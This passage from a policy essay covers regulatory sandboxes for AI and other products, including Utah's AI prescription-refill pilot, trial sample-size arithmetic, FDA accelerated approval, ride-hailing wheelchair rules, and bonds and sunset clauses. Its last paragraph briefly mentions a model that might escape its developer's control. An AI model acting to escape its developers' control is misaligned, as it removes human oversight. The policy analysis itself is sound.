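Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies ask the White House science office to waive or change federal rules for two years, with renewals up to a total of ten. The company would describe the expected benefits to consumers, business efficiency, jobs or innovation, list the risks to health, safety and consumers' finances, and explain why the benefits outweigh the risks.

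American vehicle law keeps these questions largely apart, because a public-interest finding can't replace the required basis for an exemption. Cruz's bill would weigh benefits against risks, so a large enough promised benefit could make up for a less safe product. Economists often defend such weighing, and it could help a dying patient whose only hope is an unusual device. But it works only if someone first discounts the promised benefit, and the bill gives agencies little time to do that. An agency would have 90 days to object, with a possible extension, and the White House could treat silence as consent. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the science office, which could overrule it. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025.

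A patient group could use the same process to show a real need, and the bill would require companies to report harm. As drafted, though, the bill would not revoke a company's waiver just because it never served the rural patients it had promised to help.

### Overriding state AI laws

Some in Washington would rather remove state rules altogether. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that unduly burden AI developers.

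Supporters say that fifty sets of state rules slow down useful products and favour big companies that can afford the lawyers. This argument has some merit, since a small company that wants to renew prescriptions nationwide would have to negotiate with one state after another. The National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance* (2026) suggests that sandboxes like those in Utah and Texas might satisfy the federal demand for "minimally burdensome" oversight.

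But to get relief through the sandbox, Doctronic had to name its drugs, accept checks by doctors and send the state a monthly report. A federal override would give every company relief without requiring data or a benefit from any of them. Depending on its wording, it could also cancel Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which the state's AI office supported and which limits what the chatbots may do with users' personal information.

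### Europe postpones its rules for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or form part of a medical device. Their makers must control the quality of training data, keep logs and let people oversee the system. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. The EU has postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready.

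MedTech Europe, the trade association for medical-device makers, also appealed to patients' interests, warning that applying the AI Act on top of existing device law would duplicate work and delay patients' access to new technology. The concern is reasonable, because most AI that helps diagnose disease already needs an outside assessment in Europe, and the assessors have had long backlogs. If they had also had to check devices against unfinished standards, some useful ones would have arrived late.

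The postponement also delays a protection for patients. A skin-cancer program trained mostly on pale skin may miss tumours on dark skin, and the duty to use representative data exists partly to prevent that. Existing device law requires evidence that a product works, but it is less specific about whom the training data should represent. Device makers asked for relief from duplicated rules, but duplication is a better reason to merge the two sets of checks than to delay. The delay also covers companies to which the argument about patients doesn't apply. A firm whose software rejects job applicants, for example, gained 16 months.

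## How a claimed benefit can be checked and a promise enforced

Utah let Doctronic's software renew prescriptions partly so that patients would miss fewer doses, but the contract could run its full term without anyone learning whether they did. The state could have written a better one. Drug researchers know how to test such a promise, and New York and California have spent years trying to hold Uber and Lyft to similar promises.

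### Turning the promise into a test

"Patients will keep taking their medicine" is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify which patients, how many or by when. Pharmacy researchers often count people as taking a drug if they have collected enough pills to cover at least 80 percent of the days in a period. Using that measure, and with invented figures, Doctronic could have promised that among Utahns who take blood-pressure pills and have no regular doctor, the share reaching 80 percent over a year would rise from 50 to 55 percent. This promise covers the people whose needs justified the exemption. A rise among patients who used to phone their clinic would be welcome, but it isn't the benefit Utah relaxed its rules for.

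Pill collection is an indirect measure of health benefit. It is tolerable for blood-pressure drugs because large trials have shown that people who take them have fewer strokes.

The next step is to choose a comparison group. People who sign up for a refill app might have taken their pills anyway, so comparing them with everyone else could overstate the app's benefit. Because a new service can't take every patient at once, a lottery can decide who gets it now and who waits a year, and the two groups can be compared.

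Utah could add a third group that gets the cheapest safer alternative, the year-long prescriptions that doctors can already write. If that group also reached 55 percent, the software might still be convenient, but the state wouldn't have needed to waive any rules to get the gain.

The parties should settle all this before they see any results. A company that looks first can pick the month, the drug or the kind of patient that makes its product look best. That is why Sarepta persuaded so few critics when it later excluded some boys from its Duchenne results. Utah's agreement could have fixed the date of the count, required counting everyone in the lottery, even those who quit, and set the result that would be good enough. For early-approved drugs, Kaltenboeck and colleagues similarly suggest that the FDA announce in advance how much patients should improve, and perhaps publish its staff's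 disagreements about it.

### Why the trial needs about 3,100 people

Two groups of patients will differ a little by chance even if the service does nothing. The standard error measures the typical size of these differences. If 50 percent of one group and 55 percent of the other take their medicine, with *n* people in each group, the standard error of the gap is √((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / *n*), or √(0.4975 / *n*).

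Researchers usually make two demands of a trial. A significance level of 5 percent means that a useless service should produce an apparent effect no more than 5 percent of the time, so the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors. Power of 80 percent means that a real five-point gain should pass that test four times in five. For that, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the line. Five points must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives:

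*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 people per group

With groups that size, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so any observed gap above about 3.5 points counts as an effect. Adding the year-long-prescription group would raise the total from about 3,120 people to 4,680.

A trial needs many more people as the effect gets smaller. Detecting a ten-point gain takes about 385 people per group, while detecting a 2.5-point gain takes about 6,270. If half of the lottery winners never use the service, a five-point gain among users becomes 2.5 points among everyone invited, and the trial needs four times as many people. The first phase of Utah's pilot covered 250 patients. Even with 250 in each group, a trial would detect a real five-point gain only about one time in five.

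Doctronic expected tens of thousands of users in its first year, so a large enough trial was feasible. It could also have been fairly cheap, because pharmacies already record which prescriptions people collect.

Agreement with doctors can't replace this trial, however many cases the company collects. Suppose the software and the doctors agree on every one of 1,000 renewals. If all the patients would otherwise have got the same refill by phoning a clinic, nobody takes more medicine than before. The agreement rate would also be 100 percent if half the patients left the pills at the pharmacy because they couldn't afford them. Agreement is useful evidence about whether the renewals were sensible, which is a question about safety.

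User satisfaction surveys have different problems. The company asks people who used the service, who may be pleased to have saved a phone call, but it doesn't hear from those who gave up halfway. It also has no comparison group. Nor does satisfaction show that the service works, since someone can love a medication app and still forget her pills.

### Getting the data from someone other than the company

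Regulators often rely on a company's own figures to decide whether it has kept its promise, so even an honest error can cause trouble when nobody else has the data. In California, ride-hailing companies can reclaim certain fees if their wheelchair service is good enough, and state staff judge this from data the companies submit. Lyft had to correct the response times in one such claim in December 2025, two months after filing it, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which runs the scheme.

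Outsiders can sometimes check a service by using it. For New York Lawyers for the Public Interest's *Left Behind* (2018), testers made paired requests to Uber and Lyft, one for a wheelchair-accessible car and one for an ordinary car. They found that 70 percent of the time no accessible car was available, and that none was available at the city's two big airports. The method needs no cooperation from the company, and it counts passengers who never get a ride.

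For the Utah trial, a university could link the lottery list to pharmacy records and publish the results. Doctronic could pay for this as long as the state chose the researchers, since an auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to favor it.

### Growing in stages, with an end date

Utah planned to let the software do more as doctors agreed with it more often. It could also have tied the service's growth to the benefit by limiting it to the few thousand people in the trial until the results arrived. A small service is also easier to close. Accelerated approval for drugs has no such cap, which is one reason a drug that fails its trial can have so many users by the time the results arrive.

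The agreement should then end on a fixed date, with the results due several months earlier so that officials have time to read them. It also needs to say what happens if the result is bad. It could require Doctronic to stop taking new patients at once, pay for each existing patient to see a doctor once, and hand over each patient's records. Settling this in advance protects patients from a sudden gap in treatment and removes the company's best argument for carrying on, which is that stopping would hurt patients.

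### Making drug companies finish their trials

Confirmatory drug trials are the largest test of whether regulators can enforce a promise like this. In late 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, or start within a set time afterwards. The agency can also set enrolment targets, the trial's design and a completion date, according to FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025). Companies must now report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

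The agency has used these powers. AgencyIQ's *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement* notes that the FDA sent the drug company Regeneron two refusal letters on this ground in March 2024. The letters concerned a lymphoma drug that the European Union approved that August, so the stricter rule made some American patients wait longer for it.

Waiting to approve a drug until its confirmatory trial is running may be worthwhile. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA figures showing that cancer drugs took an average of three years to convert to regular approval if the trial was already running at approval, and 4.9 years if it began later. Part of that difference arises because a trial that starts earlier finishes sooner after approval. Even so, patients take an unproven drug for nearly two years less.

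"Under way" can mean very little, though. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on the term generally expects enrolment to have started, with a realistic completion date and signs of progress. But it doesn't specify a number or percentage of patients, according to *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Parikh, Kurian and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania, argue in *Policy Recommendations for Strengthening the Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2025) that this is too weak. In prescribing records for 63,434 cancer patients, doctors' use of a drug rose by 23 percentage points after accelerated approval and by only one point after regular approval. Early sales therefore make it harder to recruit for the trial and leave the company little reason to hurry, because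 it already has nearly all the sales it will get.

They suggest that a quarter of the trial's patients should have enrolled before approval, and that the FDA should begin withdrawing a drug within six months of a failed trial unless there is a compelling reason to wait. The enrolment requirement is modest, since the company would still have to recruit the other three-quarters while the drug is on sale. For cancer drugs, as their memo acknowledges, the FDA already recommends completing all or a significant part of enrolment before approval when the trial covers the same patients the drug would be approved for.

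Parikh and colleagues also examined 181 of the FDA's written demands for confirmatory studies. Only 26 percent set an enrolment target, 30 percent said how long to follow patients, and 13 percent required that neither doctors nor patients know who was getting the drug. Companies met the requirements the FDA did specify more than 99 percent of the time. This suggests that much of the weakness was in the terms, which a regulator drafting an exemption can fix without a dispute.

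The FDA also needs to act when a trial fails, because publishing negative results was evidently not enough. Doctors kept prescribing the drugs at high rates after the results came out and cut back only after formal withdrawal.

### Wheelchair service as a condition of doing business

Ride-hailing companies had described their services as a gain for disabled people, and in a few places governments required the companies to deliver it. General disability law was not enough to ensure this. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Lyft does not have to provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles nationwide, as News 12's *Federal appeals court sides with Lyft in wheelchair accessibility lawsuit* (2026) reports.

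New York City first required car services to make a quarter of their trips in accessible vehicles by mid-2023, whether or not the passenger had asked for one. Uber, Lyft and a smaller rival, Via, sued, and a 2019 settlement let them meet a waiting-time standard instead (City & State New York, 2021). This standard was closer to what passengers wanted because it required companies to reach people in wheelchairs. They could have met the quota by sending accessible vehicles to people who didn't need them.

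Service improved substantially. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *For-Hire Vehicle Annual Accessibility Report* (2024) counts 5,800 accessible for-hire vehicles in mid-2024, up from 339 in January 2019. In the year to June 2024, the companies completed almost 560,000 requested trips in such vehicles, and 88 percent of those passengers waited ten minutes or less, above the required 80 percent. The city raised the requirement to 90 percent from March 2025 because wheelchair users still waited longer than everybody else. Only 20 percent of the smaller firms still subject to the quota met it. When the commission telephoned 963 of these firms, 28 percent could send an accessible car.

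The waiting-time rule is not solely responsible for the gain. New York also limits the number of for-hire vehicles, and the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *License Pause Report* (2026) confirms that new licences are available only for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Many drivers presumably bought a car with a ramp because they could not get a new licence otherwise.

The two sides still disagree about how to measure a wait. New York Lawyers for the Public Interest reported in February 2026 that wheelchair users wait longer, according to New York Evening Mail's *Wheelchair users face double wait times for Uber, Lyft rides*. Uber replied that drivers need time to secure a wheelchair before they start the trip in the app, which can distort the comparison. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Proposed Amendment of Wait Time Restrictions for HVFHS* had already offered a sensible solution,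 under which companies would report when the car reaches the passenger so that boarding time doesn't count.

California uses a financial incentive to promote accessible ride-hailing. Since July 2019, companies have collected ten cents on every trip. A company that spends money on accessible service and meets the state's standards in a county can claim its costs back, and the remaining money goes to local transport providers. CPUC's *2024 Annual Benchmark Report* (2025) shows that the companies' accessible trips rose from 37,879 to 91,056 in a year. But the companies completed only 60 percent of requests for accessible trips, and wheelchair users often waited at least ten minutes longer than other passengers.

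Accessible trips cost an average of $158 each, so it took the fees from nearly 1,600 ordinary rides to pay for one. Anyone who promises wheelchair service as a by-product of a new taxi business should have to explain who will pay for it. The figures may also overstate the companies' performance, because companies don't submit data for counties where they missed the standard.

One dispute over California's rules shows why definitions should be fixed early. A company can qualify for relief from the fee if at least 80 percent of requests meet a response time. Streetsblog California's *The Controversy Over How to Regulate Wheelchair Service by Uber and Lyft* (2022) describes an argument over whether to count requests that never led to a ride. Suppose 100 people ask for a car, 60 get one and 54 of those arrive on time. The company scores 54 percent if all requests count, but 90 percent if the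 40 people who never got a ride are left out.

California's fee doesn't cover driverless taxis such as Waymo's, which weren't commercially available when the legislature wrote the law in 2018 (Seamless Bay Area, *California's Access for All program*).

### What financial sandboxes showed about inclusion

Many governments opened regulatory sandboxes for financial companies hoping to reach people without bank accounts. *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), a study by a United Nations working group (the UNSGSA FinTech Working Group) and a Cambridge University research centre (CCAF), drew on interviews with more than 40 regulators and other experts. It concluded that sandboxes are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for financial inclusion and that it was too soon to put a number on their effect.

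Most companies didn't need a sandbox. Singapore's regulator gave guidance to 140 organisations and received 40 applications, and about 30 of the applicants withdrew or went ahead without a sandbox. Sandboxes were also expensive to run, and almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had badly underestimated the work. Talking to an official who knows the rules often solves the problem more cheaply.

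Malaysia's sandbox worked better. The law required companies to check a new customer's identity in person, which was hard for people in rural areas. WorldRemit, a money-transfer company, tested remote checks in the sandbox, and the central bank then changed the rule to let all such companies identify customers by selfie. The trial examined one specific rule that was plausibly keeping people out, and the change applied to WorldRemit's competitors too.

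Later work has mostly measured what sandboxes do for companies. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering Britain's sandbox. This benefits the firms and may eventually benefit customers, but it doesn't show that anyone without a bank account got one. A regulator that admits a firm in order to help those people could ask it to use a sign-up form to record how many customers had no bank account when they joined.

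### Why withdrawing permission is hard, and what helps

It can be hard for a regulator to end a popular exemption because the people affected can describe exactly what they are losing, as the FDA found with Sarepta's gene therapy. The alternatives may also have disappeared. If a rural clinic stops offering refill appointments because patients use an app, closing the app leaves those patients worse off than they were before it existed. The company has revenue it can use to contest the decision. Federal inspectors estimated that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs that were approved early and whose confirmatory trials were late.

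Officials can write terms that don't depend on their courage to act later. They can test the terms by asking what would happen if the benefit never arrived and nobody did anything.

| Tool | Result if nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power to revoke | The company carries on | Officials must win a fight |
| Sunset clause | The exemption ends | A useful service may end too |
| Bond | The company forfeits money | Useless if the sum is too small |
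| Fee on each sale | Money goes to other providers | Their service stops when the grant does |
| Exemption limited to products that serve the group | Other products never had it | Few products may qualify at first |

A *sunset clause* makes the company prove its case again before an arrangement is extended. California's fee scheme was due to expire on January 1, 2026, and legislators had several years of published results when they extended it to 2032. Kaltenboeck and colleagues are wary of automatic expiry for drugs, because it would remove the FDA's discretion when a trial is ambiguous or late for good reasons. They prefer targeted reviews and a rule requiring withdrawal to begin if a company misses its deadline without an acceptable excuse. That caution makes sense for a drug that may be keeping somebody alive. As a compromise, expiry could close the drug to new patients while existing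 ones continue taking it. The same caution isn't needed for an app that renews prescriptions, because patients can go back to a doctor.

A bond is money the company hands over at the start and earns back by keeping its promise. American coal companies must post one before they mine, and they recover it as they restore the land. Suppose a robotaxi company promises 10,000 wheelchair-accessible rides in its first year. If the bond is $100 a ride, the company loses $100 for each ride it skips but saves $158 at California's average cost, so breaking the promise is cheaper. At $200 a ride, it deposits $2 million. If it provides only 6,000 rides, it gets back $1.2 million, and the remaining $800,000 can pay someone else to provide about 5,000.

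A promise to pay is easier to enforce if the money is collected in advance. Some insurers have contracts that entitle them to refunds if a drug doesn't work, but Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that a bankrupt company may never pay. Coal regulators made a similar mistake by accepting some large companies' own guarantees instead of cash, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

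A fee can fund another provider if the company won't offer the service, but it doesn't guarantee that the service will last. The *Access For All Fund* page of San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) lists two fee-funded wheelchair services that have closed, one in September 2025 and the other in January 2026, when its grant expired.

Limiting the exemption is the simplest approach, and New York's licences show that it can work at scale. The disability coalition's proposal to reserve extra vehicle exemptions for accessible driverless cars takes the same approach. *Federal Accessibility Standards for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Fink and Giudice, 2021) goes further and proposes accessibility standards for driverless cars in general, so that access wouldn't depend on which companies needed an exemption.

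### When the demands are too heavy

Small companies have the strongest objection to requiring a trial before granting an exemption. A trial of 3,120 people may cost more than a start-up has, so only its largest competitors could afford to ask for one. Many small drug developers need early sales to pay for the confirmatory trial, and can be unable to run it if it must come first.

Stealth BioTherapeutics had this problem with a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens boys' hearts. Fewer than 150 Americans are known to have it. Stealth planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. After the FDA turned the drug down, the company laid off 30 percent of its staff. The FDA then granted accelerated approval in September 2025 and let trial enrolment begin the following year.

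Even if all 150 patients joined a trial, two groups of 75 could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 50 percent to about 72 percent. Researchers can do better by giving each patient the drug and the placebo in turn, or by comparing patients with careful records of how the disease usually progresses. A regulator may still have to accept weaker evidence from such a small trial, but that shouldn't become a reason to relax the standard for a company with 20,000 customers.

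Some trials struggle to recruit patients because nobody required them early enough. The FDA approved Folotyn, a drug for a rare lymphoma, in 2009, before the trials meant to confirm its benefit were running. Enrolment became harder as doctors began using the drug routinely. The current trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

Other benefits take longer to appear than any sandbox lasts. A drop in strokes, for example, might take a decade to show up. In the meantime, officials can use an earlier measure, such as blood pressure, provided they keep the exemption small and continue to count strokes. They can also share the cost of testing with a small firm by letting it use public pharmacy records or by running one trial for several similar products. Utah has about 40 new healthcare proposals waiting, and some of them could surely use the same comparison group.

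### Products that change every month, and harm that can't be undone

A drug stays the same after its trial, but an AI company may replace its model several times during a one-year trial. Upstart gave up its no-action letter for this reason. Requiring a new trial for each update would either stop the company from updating its product, even to fix safety problems, or drive the company away.

Outcome rules work well even when the software keeps changing. New York regulates how long passengers wait for an accessible car, not how Uber's software finds one, so Uber can rewrite the software every night. A refill service could likewise keep assigning a small share of new patients at random to ordinary care for a while, which would give a running estimate of the benefit whatever version is in use. Bonds and sunset clauses also work, since neither depends on the version.

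Safety has to be checked more often than once a year, because a bad update can hurt people long before a yearly figure changes. The company can rerun a fixed set of difficult cases before each release, keep some patients on the old version for comparison, and return to full review by doctors after any major change. The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices agree with it in advance on which changes they may make and how they will test them.

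Tools that rely on correcting mistakes don't work if the first failure is a catastrophe. A sunset clause can't recall copies of a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it run. A bond can't compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic, and staged expansion offers little protection if one user in the first stage can start one. A regulator could measure the medical benefit of such a model perfectly and still be unable to correct a mistake about its risk, so the evidence on safety has to come before release.

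Limiting an exemption to certain uses still helps somewhat here. A developer might relax its safeguards on biology questions only for named researchers at a hospital laboratory, on monitored accounts. Patients could still get much of the claimed benefit, since new drugs would reach them through such laboratories anyway, and far fewer people could misuse the model. Such a limit wouldn't help with a model that might escape its developer's control, because that danger begins before any customer has access.
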